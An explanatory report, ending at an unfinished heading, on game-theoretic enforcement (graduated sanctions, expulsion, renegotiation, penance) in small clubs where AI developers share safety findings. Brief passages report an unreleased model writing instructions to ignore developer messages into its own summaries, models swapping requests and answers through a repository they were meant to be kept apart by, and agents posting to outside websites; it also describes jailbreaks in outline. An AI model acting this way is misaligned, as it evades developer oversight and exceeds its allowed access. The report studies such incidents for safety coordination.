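# Sanctions and credible expulsion in small clubs for sharing AI safety information

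## Why a small club has trouble punishing its members

A safety information club is a closed group whose members share safety findings with one another and can withhold them from outsiders. In AI, the members would be the few companies that build the most capable models. These companies compete for customers, staff and investment but face many of the same technical dangers, so a flaw that one discovers is often worth knowing about for the others. At least one such group exists. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to exchange safety findings.

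A club like this is only worth having if its members share safety information, but each member would rather receive more than it gives. The heaviest penalty is expulsion, which may hurt the remaining members too much for them to use it.

### What members share and what it costs them

A contribution is a useful safety finding that a member shares even though doing so puts it at some disadvantage. The simplest example is a jailbreak, which is a way of wording or disguising a request so that a model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a developer that hears of it early can fix its own model before attackers try it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum helped notify researchers at rival firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

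Members might also report that a model misbehaved in training or testing. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that wrote instructions to ignore developer messages into its own running summaries of its work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another case, models in training runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate used an internal software repository to swap requests and answers. Any company that trains models in a similar way can check for the same weakness. OpenAI made these incidents public, but a club matters more for findings that a company will not publish or wants to share before it has finished investigating.

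A developer's tests might also reveal a dangerous capability, such as its newest model being able to talk an untrained person through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Rivals a few months behind would like to know about the capability, and which test revealed it, before their own models reach the same point.

Sharing a finding takes staff time to write it up, remove customer data and trade secrets, get legal approval and answer questions. This is probably the smallest burden of sharing. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* estimated that sharing news of cyberattacks probably cost less than $100,000, including the fee for joining a specialised organisation. That is a small sum for a large AI developer.

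The other drawbacks of sharing are harder to quantify. A company that admits a failure to its rivals risks embarrassment if the news reaches customers or the press. It may also create evidence for a lawsuit or a regulator. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed legal protection for companies that report, because they would otherwise be expected to hold back whatever might increase their exposure. Sharing the finding also helps competitors, who can learn from the failure without going through it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) acknowledged that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage.

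Firms may overrate these dangers. The Congressional Research Service saw some evidence that companies' fears about sharing information about cyberattacks were exaggerated, but thought those fears might still be the main thing keeping companies from sharing. A council of American industry groups that exchange this information told government auditors that members often find the benefits hard to see, while "the risks and costs of sharing are direct and foreseeable."

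### Why each member is tempted to withhold

Five companies can act on a warning about a jailbreak as well as one can, and the sender can choose who gets it. Economists often use the term "club good" for something that many can use at once but that its owners can keep from outsiders, such as a subscription database. Because members can withhold warnings from a company, the club can use exclusion as a punishment.

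A club can't fully keep its information from outsiders, because recipients can leak it and an alert outsider can sometimes infer a flaw from its fix. The club also can't take back findings it has already shared, so an expelled member loses only future information. Some of that information would be hard to get elsewhere. For example, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, describes safety tools that the Forum hopes to distribute to developers but considers too sensitive to publish.

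A member receives the others' findings as long as it stays in the club, whether or not it shares its own. This tempts members to free-ride, which means receiving the others' findings while withholding their own.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, worked out how strong the temptation is in a model with two firms. Firm *i* spends an amount *x*ᵢ on security and passes on a share θᵢ of what it learns, where θᵢ lies between 0 (nothing) and 1 (everything). Its chance of a breach, *P*ᵢ, falls with its own spending and also with what arrives from the other firm, firm *j*. If a breach would cost it *L*ᵢ, its total expected cost is

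*P*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, θⱼ*x*ⱼ) · *L*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ

Both firms have lower costs than they would alone if an outside authority sets how much each one shares and enforces it for free. But if each firm chooses its own level, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither firm gains by changing only its own) is for both to share nothing.

This is because firm *i*'s own sharing level, θᵢ, does not appear in the formula. Sharing affects firm *i* only through the other firm's reaction, which does not help firm *i*, because a firm that receives more information spends less on its own security and so has less to share in return.

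This result holds even though sharing in the model takes no staff time and causes no embarrassment. Gordon and colleagues also left out rivalry on purpose, and noted that profiting from a competitor's breach would in itself give a firm some reason to keep quiet. AI developers therefore have more reasons to withhold information than the firms in the model do. But the model's firms choose how much to share only once, so neither can respond to the other's withholding by sharing less later. Members of a real club interact repeatedly, and can decide whether to share next month's findings based on how others behaved this month.

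Without such an arrangement, companies have a poor record of sharing computer security information. Since 1998, the United States has encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, nonprofit bodies through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. Gordon and colleagues found little evidence on how much members shared in the early years, but what they found suggested that they shared very little. According to the Congressional Research Service, the food industry's centre closed because its members did not share enough.

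### Monitoring, graduated sanctions and exclusion

A club that wants to make its members contribute first needs monitoring, which is any way for members to learn whether another member has contributed what it should. For example, an auditor might read each company's incident logs, or members might compare what a company told them with what outside researchers discover about it.

A club that finds a breach can apply graduated sanctions, which start small and grow as breaches become more serious or are repeated. It might first complain privately, then send the offender findings a few weeks late, then stop sharing one category of findings with it. Sanctions could also be financial. The IAPS proposal for a reporting framework includes a kind of bond, which developers pay before they join and get back in instalments for as long as they take part in good faith.

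The club's last resort is to exclude a member. It can suspend the member, which temporarily removes some or all of their access and leaves them a way to regain it, or expel them from the club with no promise of readmission.

These penalties are meant to work mainly as threats. A club that regularly has to expel members has already failed to get their contributions, so the penalties' effect depends on whether members considering withholding information believe the club would punish them.

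### When a threat is worth believing

Raeburn and Zollman (2016) give an example in *The Game Theorist's Guide to Parenting*. A family is driving off on holiday, and Julie keeps poking her little brother. Her father says that if she does it again, he will turn the car around and cancel the trip. She stops, but then remembers that he has paid for the holiday, planned it and talked about how badly he needs it. She concludes that cancelling would punish him as much as her, and pokes her brother again.

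A threat is credible if those who made it would still want to carry it out after the breach. The father's threat would hurt Julie, but it isn't credible. Raeburn and Zollman suggest that he threaten something he would not mind doing, such as replacing her morning cartoon with a visit to an art museum.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) analysed threats like the father's, which the person making them has no incentive to carry out before or after the offence. In one of his examples, ending a country's foreign aid altogether may hurt both donor and recipient so much that the recipient does not take the threat seriously. If the donor instead makes a small cut for each small misuse of funds, the recipient has more reason to believe the threat, and the first few cuts teach it what to expect. This is a good argument for graduated sanctions in a club. Suspending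 a member for two weeks does the others little harm, and they have an obvious motive to do it because they expect to deal with that member for years.

Schelling also noticed that small steps can help the offender. A member can withhold information gradually by reporting late, reporting vaguely, or leaving out the one detail others need to reproduce the problem. No single lapse looks serious enough to justify drastic action.

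Another way to make a threat believable is to take the decision away from those who would regret carrying it out. Raeburn and Zollman mention schools that bar failing students from sport. When the star baseball player fails economics, the coach has to leave him out of the next game, however much the team needs him. The school has authority over the team, but nobody has that authority over a club of rival developers unless its members create a body to hold it. Members who wrote an automatic rule can also usually vote to waive it.

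### The member who matters most

A threat to expel therefore works only if expulsion would hurt the offender without doing too much harm to the members who carry it out. In a group of three to six firms, these two conditions conflict, most of all when the offender is the member with the most valuable findings.

A club's best contributor loses the least if expelled, and expelling it hurts the other members the most. In a hypothetical club of five developers, A to E, A's findings are worth 10 a year to each other member, and each of the other four produces findings worth 2 a year to every fellow member. If the club expels E, E loses 16 a year and each remaining member loses 2. If it expels A, A loses only 8, and each remaining member loses 10 of the 16 it had been receiving.

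A member who shares nothing is no great loss, and the others could expel it without regret. Partial breaches are harder to punish. If A holds back half of its findings, the other half is still worth 5 to each member, more than twice what anyone else provides. Expelling A would mean losing that value, along with the hope that A will go back to sharing in full.

Even when all members contribute equally, expelling one from a small club deprives the others of a large share of the information they receive. In a club of fifty, each remaining member loses about 2 percent of what it receives. In a club of six it loses a fifth, and in a club of three it loses half.

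Expelling a member is riskier when the club shares safety findings, because the expelled developer goes on building models without the other members' warnings. If one of those models does serious damage, people outside the industry suffer, and the remaining members may face public anger and new rules.

### Three questions to keep apart

Enforcement in a small club depends on whether members can detect a breach, whether expulsion would hurt the offender, and whether the other members would carry it out.

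Breaches are hard to detect because a member commits one by failing to share information. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. It did so the day after independent researchers, who had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, published a report on the episode. OpenAI may have told other developers privately, so the episode does not prove that it withheld anything from a club, but it does show that a large incident can stay out of view until outsiders happen to find evidence of it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, written by the policy researcher Zaheed Kara and published the same month, concludes that current legal reporting rules do not reliably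 bring such incidents to light or spread their lessons to other developers.

A member may also have a legitimate reason for staying silent. Under the disclosure procedure Fried and Sabin described, OpenAI allows itself six business days to publish a simple case, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases involving other companies. Legal and security obligations can delay publication further. A member that has said nothing for a month may be hiding something, may still be investigating, or may have nothing to report.

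Punishment is even harder if the club has never settled what each member owes. Schelling recalled that in 1950 the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid promised larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it had not fixed the base allotments, so nobody could check afterwards whether a country had gained or lost, and the promise was hard to believe.

Whether expulsion would hurt a member depends on its outside option, meaning what it would have outside the club. A developer that has a large safety team, reads everything its rivals publish and hires some of their staff may lose little. Other meeting places also reduce the loss. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own safety standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, so a company expelled from one group might still meet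 the same rivals in another. The Frontier Model Forum announced in its February 2026 update that it intends to try sharing with AI developers that are not members. This could also make expulsion less of a threat, since an expelled member might still receive some of what the Forum shares.

Better monitoring does not settle whether a club would expel a member it caught, because that depends on what the other members would lose. Even if an audit proved that the most valuable member had withheld a serious finding, the rest might keep that member so they could go on receiving what it shares. A member that knows this has little need to hide what it withholds. A club whose members are all easy to replace may have the opposite problem, being willing to expel violators but never catching any.

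No public record shows a club of this kind suspending or expelling an AI developer. The one known agreement dates only from March 2025, participation is voluntary, and the exchanges are confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says it was unclear from outside how members implement and use the agreement, and the Forum's public descriptions of it mention no penalty for withholding. The evidence therefore has to be indirect. Game theory can identify when a threat of exclusion would work among a few firms that deal with one another repeatedly. Laboratory experiments show what people do when they can vote a free-rider out, though the players are mostly strangers with little at stake. Studies of fisheries, pastures and trade associations cover groups that have policed themselves for years, but their breaches are often easier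 to see than a missing report. Case histories of other clubs, including some that needed the member they wanted to punish, come closest to the AI developers' situation, but they are few and each has its own peculiarities. The developers' published commitments and competition law limit which of these lessons an AI club could act on.

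## Repeated games: when the threat of exclusion keeps a few firms contributing

When the same companies share findings month after month, a company that withholds its own can lose what the others would have sent it later. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and they have worked out how likely and how large that loss must be to keep members contributing.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, applied the idea to companies that exchange computer security information. They treated sharing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by withholding information no matter what the others do, though all would be better off if everyone shared. In their design, a public rating system gives firms an imperfect view of one another's conduct, and firms cooperate if they are patient enough.

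### A club of equal members

Suppose a club has *n* identical members, and in each period every member has one finding. Sharing it lowers the member's own payoff by *c* and raises each other member's payoff by *b*. If everyone shares, each member gets (*n* − 1)*b* − *c* per period. A member that withholds while the others share gets (*n* − 1)*b*. An expelled member neither shares nor receives findings, so its payoff is zero.

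Members care less about later payoffs than about immediate ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they give next period's payoff relative to today's. A steady payoff of *x* per period is worth *x*/(1 − δ) in total.

Assume for now that the others notice every breach at once and expel the offender for good. Withholding brings (*n* − 1)*b* once and nothing afterwards, while contributing brings (*n* − 1)*b* − *c* in every period. Contributing is at least as good when

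δ ≥ *c* / ((*n* − 1)*b*)

In a club of four members with *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, each member receives 6 per period, gives up 3 to contribute and nets 3. The threshold for δ is 3/6, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, contributing is worth 30 in total and withholding only 6, so the threat of expulsion is more than enough to deter withholding.

The threshold rises if members have a good outside option. If an expelled developer could still get findings worth 2 per period elsewhere, it would lose 4 per period instead of 6, and δ would have to be at least 3/4. If it could get findings worth 3, no δ below 1 would be enough.

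### The folk theorem

This threshold is a simple case of the folk theorem. If the same players expect to keep meeting and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

The harder part is making the punishment credible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, pointed out that "it must also be in the interest of the punishers to punish." They described a simple solution by the economist James Friedman, in which everyone responds to a breach by playing as they would in a one-off game. In a safety club, nobody would share anything again. Each member would go along with this, since sharing alone only costs it money, but the punishment would hurt the members who kept sharing as much as the one that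 broke the agreement.

Fudenberg and Maskin's proof uses temporary punishments. With two players, each holds the other to a low payoff for a set number of periods after a breach, and then they cooperate again. With more than two players, the proof also requires a way to reward those who carried out the punishment.

Universal withholding is also an equilibrium, however patient the members are, so the folk theorem does not predict that they will contribute. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, players with a discount factor below one half can only defect, and at one half cooperation becomes possible alongside many other outcomes. Patient developers would still have to agree on what each must contribute and expect the others to comply.

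### Breaches that the others miss

A real club will not catch every breach. Let *p* be the chance that the others detect a member's withholding and expel it. Withholding once saves *c* but puts all the member's later payoffs at risk, so contributing pays when

*p* ≥ *c*(1 − δ) / (δ((*n* − 1)*b* − *c*))

Patient members will contribute even if the club misses most breaches. In the four-member club at δ = 0.9, a member that withholds saves 3 and risks a future worth 27, so it will contribute if the others catch at least one breach in nine. The required share rises to a quarter at δ = 0.8 and two thirds at δ = 0.6.

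The threat of exclusion works for routine findings but may fail for the most important ones. If the others would catch half of all breaches, a member that withholds a finding can expect to lose 13.5. It would then withhold a finding whenever it would lose more than that by sharing, as it might with a test result that reveals how its newest model works. Even if the others caught every breach, the threat couldn't make a member give up more than its place in the club is worth.

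Late detection also weakens the threat. If a member can withhold for *d* periods before the others find out, the condition when detection is certain becomes δ*ᵈ* ≥ *c*/((*n* − 1)*b*). At δ = 0.9, the four-member club can tolerate a delay of six periods but not seven.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a much more general version of this trade-off. Cooperation breaks down when players discount the future heavily relative to how well the available signals reveal a breach. The longer informative evidence takes to arrive, the more patient players must be to cooperate. Even a developer with a ten-year plan is effectively impatient if the others learn almost nothing about its conduct from one year to the next.

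### False alarms and small penalties

The others may also punish a member that did nothing wrong, such as one that had no incidents to report. Suppose a contributor in the four-member club faces a 5 percent chance of wrongful expulsion each period. If the other three always stay and δ = 0.9, the value of contributing falls from 30 to 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 20.7. If all four members run the same risk and the club folds when only two are left, the value falls to about 13.

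False alarms also make withholding more tempting, because a member that may lose its place anyway has less reason to protect it. Even with the other three in place, the chance of expulsion after withholding has to be at least 0.21, almost twice the minimum without false alarms.

Temporary suspension wastes less than permanent expulsion. Suppose the club's evidence indicates guilt in half of the periods when a member withholds findings and in 5 percent of the periods when it contributes. A four-period suspension is then long enough to deter withholding, and a contributor's place is worth about 26, compared with 20.7 under permanent expulsion. The club also loses an innocent member's findings for only four periods rather than permanently.

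Starting small also lets a club collect more evidence before it does anything drastic. With the same error rates, a contributor has a 1 in 400 chance of looking guilty twice in a row, while a member that keeps withholding has a 1 in 4 chance. The club could therefore wait until a member looks guilty a second time before suspending it. This works less well if the errors have a lasting cause. For example, a developer with unusually few incidents could look guilty every time.

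There is a respectable argument against small penalties. Pearce (1992), quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), argued that milder punishment on weaker evidence is usually less efficient, because weak evidence is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. For example, suppose the four-member club expelled members only on evidence that would wrongly implicate a contributor 0.5 percent of the time and catch one breach in eight. This would deter withholding, and a contributor's place would be worth almost 29, more than under the four-period suspension.

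A new club of AI developers probably couldn't use this approach, because it would need experience to know its error rates, and its members would have to believe that it would expel someone. Small penalties would be easier to use, but they require benefits that can be withheld separately, and few details of such benefits exist yet for AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists membership criteria and tiered access among the arrangements that planners of an information-sharing body could still explore.

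### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied how a cartel could police itself when its members can't see one another's output. Their model assumes that the industry is stable and that firms choose only how much to produce. It also assumes that each firm's output is private, while all other information is public. The market price is an imperfect signal of how much the firms produced, because demand also affects it.

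The firms agree to restrict output and set a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. Producing a little more than agreed brings a firm extra profit now but makes a return to competition more likely, and in equilibrium these effects cancel out.

No firm in Green and Porter's model ever cheats, but price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know weak demand caused the low price, and they punish anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they stopped. Green and Porter thought American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their model well. Estimates for that industry were close to those in their worked example, where a price war starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

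For a safety club, then, a rule against silence deters withholding only if the club applies it even to members it believes are innocent. If a plausible explanation were always enough to escape the penalty, a developer with something to hide would give one too. Companies will find it hard to punish a member they believe is innocent, especially when they would all gain from waiving the penalty. The cartel's partial remedy is to give up some profit in normal times so that price wars are rarer and shorter. A club could similarly ask for less than full sharing, perhaps only of serious incidents, so that honest members trigger the penalty less often.

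Collective punishment carries over less well to safety clubs. Green and Porter's firms sell the same product at one price, so they can't punish a suspect without punishing everyone. A safety club can cut off only the suspect, so it has little reason to cut off three innocent members as well.

### Expelling a member whom the group would miss

*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) starts from the objection that expulsion hurts those who carry it out. In its opening parable, a tribe decides to drive out anyone who avoids the communal hunt. A strong hunter named Uurguu stays away on the first day. He argues that he will have as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow and that the others will eat better if they keep him, but they expel him immediately.

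In the model behind the parable, players vote in each round on whom to exclude and then decide whether to cooperate. Output per member rises with the number who cooperate, so excluding a willing contributor lowers it. One vote is enough to exclude a player for one round, and voting does not reduce the voter's payoff. All players follow a strategy called Banishment. They cooperate until the last round, and they vote out anyone who defected, cast an unprovoked vote, or failed to vote against an offender.

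That last rule solves the problem posed by Uurguu. The group as a whole would gain by forgiving him, but any single member who spared him would be expelled next. If players discount the future little enough, everyone cooperates in every round except the last. However, the equilibrium only rules out gains for a player acting alone. Members could still agree together to forgive an offender, which would be easy for three or four companies in a meeting.

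Unusually, players in this model can cooperate until the last round even when they know which round it is. Everyone defects in that round, so the group loses nothing by excluding someone from it, which makes the threat of exclusion credible. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen admitted that this depends on "a razor's-edge choice", because players are indifferent about casting the final vote. If players get even slight satisfaction from punishing wrongdoers, they are no longer indifferent, and cooperation until the last round becomes the only equilibrium.

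The result also requires that being in the group is worth something even when nobody cooperates, and that a member would lose more by being expelled than by cooperating. A safety club may not meet this condition. If no member shares, membership is worth nothing unless it brings a separate benefit, such as better standing with regulators or customers. In the four-member club, that benefit would have to be at least 3.3 per period at δ = 0.9.

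Hirshleifer and Rasmusen did not think their model fitted competing sellers in a concentrated market. Such firms usually can't expel a rival from the market, and if they could, they would be glad to see it go, so they might expel one that had broken no rule. AI developers have mixed incentives. They would lose an expelled rival's warnings, but they might also gain customers if it had to find every flaw by itself. That possible gain makes the threat of expulsion more credible, but it also gives members reason to doubt that an expulsion is fair, so a club would need to show that the expelled member had broken a rule.

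The threat of exclusion can also enforce bad rules. In one of the paper's examples, six players follow a harmful custom because they fear exclusion, and each ends up with 125 instead of the 200 they could have had. Developers could use the same threat to keep a member from publishing findings that outsiders ought to know.

### Why a victim might keep quiet

The discussion so far assumes that members share any evidence they have of a breach. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) examines whether a member that discovers a breach would want to tell the others.

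In the main example, Ann, Bob and Carol form three partnerships. Each pair meets in private at random times, and each partner decides how much effort to put in for the other. More effort is better for both, but it raises the gain from shirking. Before each meeting, the partners can report what happened in earlier ones, though they can only leave out meetings, not invent them.

If each pair relies only on its own relationship, it can sustain effort of at most λ/*r*, where λ is how often the pair meets and *r* is the players' discount rate. If the players had to report everything, and the two innocent ones shunned an offender forever, they could sustain twice as much effort, because shirking on one partner would mean losing both.

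But reporting is voluntary. Suppose Ann shirks on Bob, and Bob then meets Carol, who doesn't know. If Bob tells her, they will both shun Ann. They then have only each other to lose, so they have to drop to the level of effort that a pair can sustain alone. If he says nothing, Carol will make the original effort and he can shirk on her. Whenever the original effort is more than a pair could sustain, Bob does better by keeping quiet. Ali and Miller proved that no equilibrium with permanent ostracism gives any player more than it could get from separate two-way relationships.

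If Ann will eventually be readmitted, Bob has another reason not to shirk on Carol. Shirking would delay his chance to work with Ann again, because he would have to wait for forgiveness himself. Ali and Miller proved that temporary ostracism does strictly better than permanent ostracism when *r* < 2λ(*n* − 3). This condition requires at least four players. With four players and each pair meeting about once a year, it holds for any discount rate below 200 percent a year. The offenders' return dates also have to be independent. If everyone were forgiven on the same day, the construction would bring no improvement over permanent ostracism.

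For three players, Ali and Miller built a different equilibrium in which an offender can return to cooperation after penance, a period when it works while its partner does nothing in return. They could not easily extend this to larger groups, where players may not know who else is guilty.

This argument fits AI developers who share privately, for example when one company promises another the details of a flaw and then sends only half of them. It fits less well when every finding goes to all members at once. Ali and Miller also found that permanent ostracism works again if the times of meetings are public and the players can prove what happened, because partners who keep quiet about a meeting that everyone knows took place reveal that they are hiding something. A club could get a similar effect by recording each request and reply in a log that all members can see, although recording only the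 times would not be enough.

### What changes with three to six members

Small clubs find it easier to work out who broke a rule. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that patient players can sustain cooperation even when signals are noisy, provided that a breach by one player leaves different evidence from a breach by any other. If a flaw has clearly been known inside the industry for months, a club of four has few members to check. But if two of them build their models in similar ways, the club may be unable to tell which one broke the rule.

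Monitoring also takes less effort in a small club. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, found that larger groups need more patience or more information to cooperate, and that penalties aimed at individuals can work in groups where collective penalties would fail. One monitoring scheme they analysed is a random audit. If a club of four thoroughly audits one randomly chosen member each period, it catches withholding a quarter of the time, more than twice as often as it needs to at δ = 0.9. If findings overlap so much that each member receives a total of 6 however many members join, one audit per period is enough for up to nine members. Bowles and Gintis (2007), in *Cooperation*, similarly concluded that cooperation among self-interested players falls off quickly as groups grow and errors become more common.

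The drawback of a small club is that losing a member changes the game for those who remain. The table holds *b* = 2 and *c* = 3 fixed and varies only the number of members.

| Members | Received per period | Kept after paying *c* | Lowest δ if detection is certain | Lowest *p* at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
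| 2 | 2 | −1 | none | none |

If a club of six expels one member, the other five can carry on much as before. If a club of four expels one, each remaining member's net gain falls from 3 to 1 per period, and the share of breaches the club must catch rises from a ninth to a third. Members with a discount factor of 0.6 would contribute in a club of four but not in a club of three, so a single expulsion would end their club. In a club of three, every member is pivotal, meaning that the other two would no longer benefit from the club without that member.

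### How long developers expect to need one another

The discount factor also has to account for the chance that the club stops mattering. If that chance is *h* each period, δ in the formulas becomes δ(1 − *h*). If a developer has a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and sees a 50 percent chance of the club becoming worthless within a year, its effective factor is 0.45. That is below the four-member threshold, so the developer would withhold even if the others were certain to notice.

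Sharing more often can make up for much of this. If the same members exchange findings every month, and monthly costs and benefits stay in the same proportion, the effective factor is about 0.94 per month. The club then has to catch only about 7 percent of breaches each month, or be certain to discover withholding within ten months. A club can therefore survive fast-moving technology if evidence about its members also arrives quickly.

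A developer that expects a decisive lead is harder to keep contributing. As it pulls ahead, its rivals' findings may become less useful to it, and sharing its own may do it more harm because they could help the rivals catch up. If the leader in a four-member club gets only 1.2 from each other member's findings, its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.83. If it gets 1, it only breaks even by contributing, so the threat of exclusion gives it no reason to contribute. Once the others expect the leader to stop, they have reason to hold back as well.

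A known final date can remove every firm's reason to contribute. No firm has a reason to contribute in the last period, so exclusion can't punish a firm for withholding in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin noted that when the prisoner's dilemma has a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for nobody to cooperate, although experiments suggest that people often cooperate anyway. A merger, a government takeover, or a law that replaced the club on a set date could create such a last period. An uncertain end is much less damaging, since it only lowers δ.

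Developers may also disagree about when the relationship will end. A company that privately expects to pull ahead within six months can start withholding now, while the others still expect a long relationship and keep sending it their findings. If the others take six months to notice, expulsion will deprive it only of warnings it no longer needs.

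## Is it credible to expel a member the club cannot do without?

The threat of expulsion is weakest against the member whose findings the others most want. An example with invented numbers illustrates how weak it is and what a club could do instead.

### A club with one major developer

Suppose a club has one major developer, M, and three smaller ones. In each period, M shares findings worth 6 to each other member and loses 2 by sharing. Each smaller member shares findings worth 2 to each other member and loses 5 by sharing. The smaller firms lose more because they have fewer staff to write up findings and more to fear from a larger rival.

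| Who shares | M's net payoff | Each smaller member's net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| M and three smaller members | 4 | 5 |
| M and two smaller members | 2 | 3 |
| M and one smaller member | 0 | 1 |
| Three smaller members without M | 0 | −1 |

Without M, the smaller members would each give up 5 to receive 4, so they would stop sharing and everyone would get 0. This makes M pivotal. The club can expel one of the smaller members and still benefit everyone who remains. After a second expulsion, M would only break even.

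### Would the offender have gone back to sharing?

How much the others lose by expelling M depends on what M would have done if it had stayed. If M was never going to share again, they lose nothing, because exchanging information among themselves leaves them worse off whether or not M is in the club. If M would have gone back to sharing, each of them loses 5 in every later period, or 50 in total at δ = 0.9.

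The others can't be sure which of these is true. Suppose they forgive M and find out one period later whether it has resumed sharing. If it has, each of them is 50 better off than if they had expelled it. If it hasn't, each has lost 1 and can stop sharing then. Forgiving M is the better bet if the chance that it resumes is above 1 in 51, so even members who deeply distrust M have reason to give it another chance, and M can work this out before it withholds anything.

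The other members are also tempted to forgive a smaller member, but they have less to lose. If they expel one that would have resumed sharing, each remaining member loses 2 per period. The club also keeps working in the meantime, so it can wait for a better offer from the offender.

### How much M can hold back

M could share less without stopping altogether. If its findings are worth *v* to each smaller member, each nets *v* − 1, so M could cut *v* from 6 to about 1 before the others would rather dissolve the club. If M's costs fell in proportion, it would save less than 2 per period, while the other three would lose 15 between them.

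This calculation leaves out the smaller members' own temptation to withhold. As M's findings become less valuable, a smaller member has less to lose from expulsion. At δ = 0.9, the smaller members would stop contributing once *v* fell below about 1.6, even if the club detected every breach. If the club detected only half of breaches, they would stop once *v* fell below about 2.1.

Those figures depend on the smaller members still believing that the club would expel them. Once *v* falls below 3, expelling any one of them would leave the other two worse off than with no club. M can make every member pivotal by holding back half of what it used to share, and then no threat of expulsion is easy to believe.

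### Agreeing to drop the punishment

In game theory, renegotiation means that players agree after a breach to drop the planned punishment because they would all gain by dropping it. Farrell and Maskin (1989) explained in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that this is a problem for much of the theory of repeated games, because the usual test of a credible punishment considers only players acting alone and so allows punishments that "hurt the innocent as well as the guilty."

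Ending the club after M's breach passes the usual test of credibility, but if all four resume sharing together, M gets 4 instead of 0 and the others get 5. Farrell and Maskin thought it inconsistent to assume that players can agree to cooperate at the start but not after one of them has cheated.

They proposed a stricter test. An agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leaves all the players worse off than they would be in another situation the same agreement could produce. A plan to end the club after a breach fails the test, because the same plan includes full sharing, which everyone prefers. A club in which nobody ever shares passes trivially, so passing doesn't necessarily make an agreement good.

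Farrell and Maskin also worked out two conditions that a punishment between two patient players must meet to pass their test. It must keep the offender below its normal payoff, even if the offender does its best to limit the damage, and leave the other player at least as well off as before. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 3.

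After a breach, the offender cooperates for a set number of periods while the victim does not, and then both return to normal. The victim gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 during the punishment, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. If the offender refuses to cooperate, the punishment starts again. If the victim fails to carry out the punishment, the victim is punished instead of the offender.

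Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, had shown that punishments like this can sustain every outcome that ordinary threats can, if the players are patient enough. This is special to the prisoner's dilemma, where an offender can be made worse off by doing something that helps its victim. Farrell and Maskin found that renegotiation is a bigger obstacle in other games. For example, two firms that compete on price can sustain full collusion only if each gets almost a third or more of the profits.

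### Penance for M

Sharing safety findings is enough like the prisoner's dilemma for the same solution to work. Suppose that M, after a breach, does penance for one period by sharing its findings and receiving none, while the others continue to share among themselves. Each of the others still receives 10, gives up 5 and nets 5, so they would gain nothing by waiving the punishment.

The table shows M's options at δ = 0.9. For each sequence, the last column gives the constant payoff per period that would be worth the same to M.

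| What M does | M's payoffs | Equivalent steady payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never withholds | 4, 4, 4, … | 4 |
| Withholds once, then does penance | 6, −2, 4, … | 3.66 |
| Is due to do penance and accepts | −2, 4, 4, … | 3.4 |
| Is due to do penance but refuses for one period | 0, −2, 4, … | 3.06 |

M does best if it never withholds. If it has already withheld, it does better to accept penance immediately than to put it off.

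Penance deters M as well as a believable threat of expulsion would, provided the club notices every breach. By withholding, M gains 2 now and loses 6 in the next period, so penance works if δ is at least 1/3. Permanent expulsion has the same threshold. According to Farrell and Maskin, van Damme also found that making the punishment renegotiation-proof did not require more patience in the two-player game.

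The smaller members could even gain from M's penance if they stopped sharing with one another during it. Each would receive 6 from M and give up nothing, compared with their usual 5. That would give them a reason to insist on the punishment, but also a reason to accuse M falsely. If they keep sharing among themselves, that temptation disappears, but they have no strong reason to hold M to its penance.

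### When penance fails

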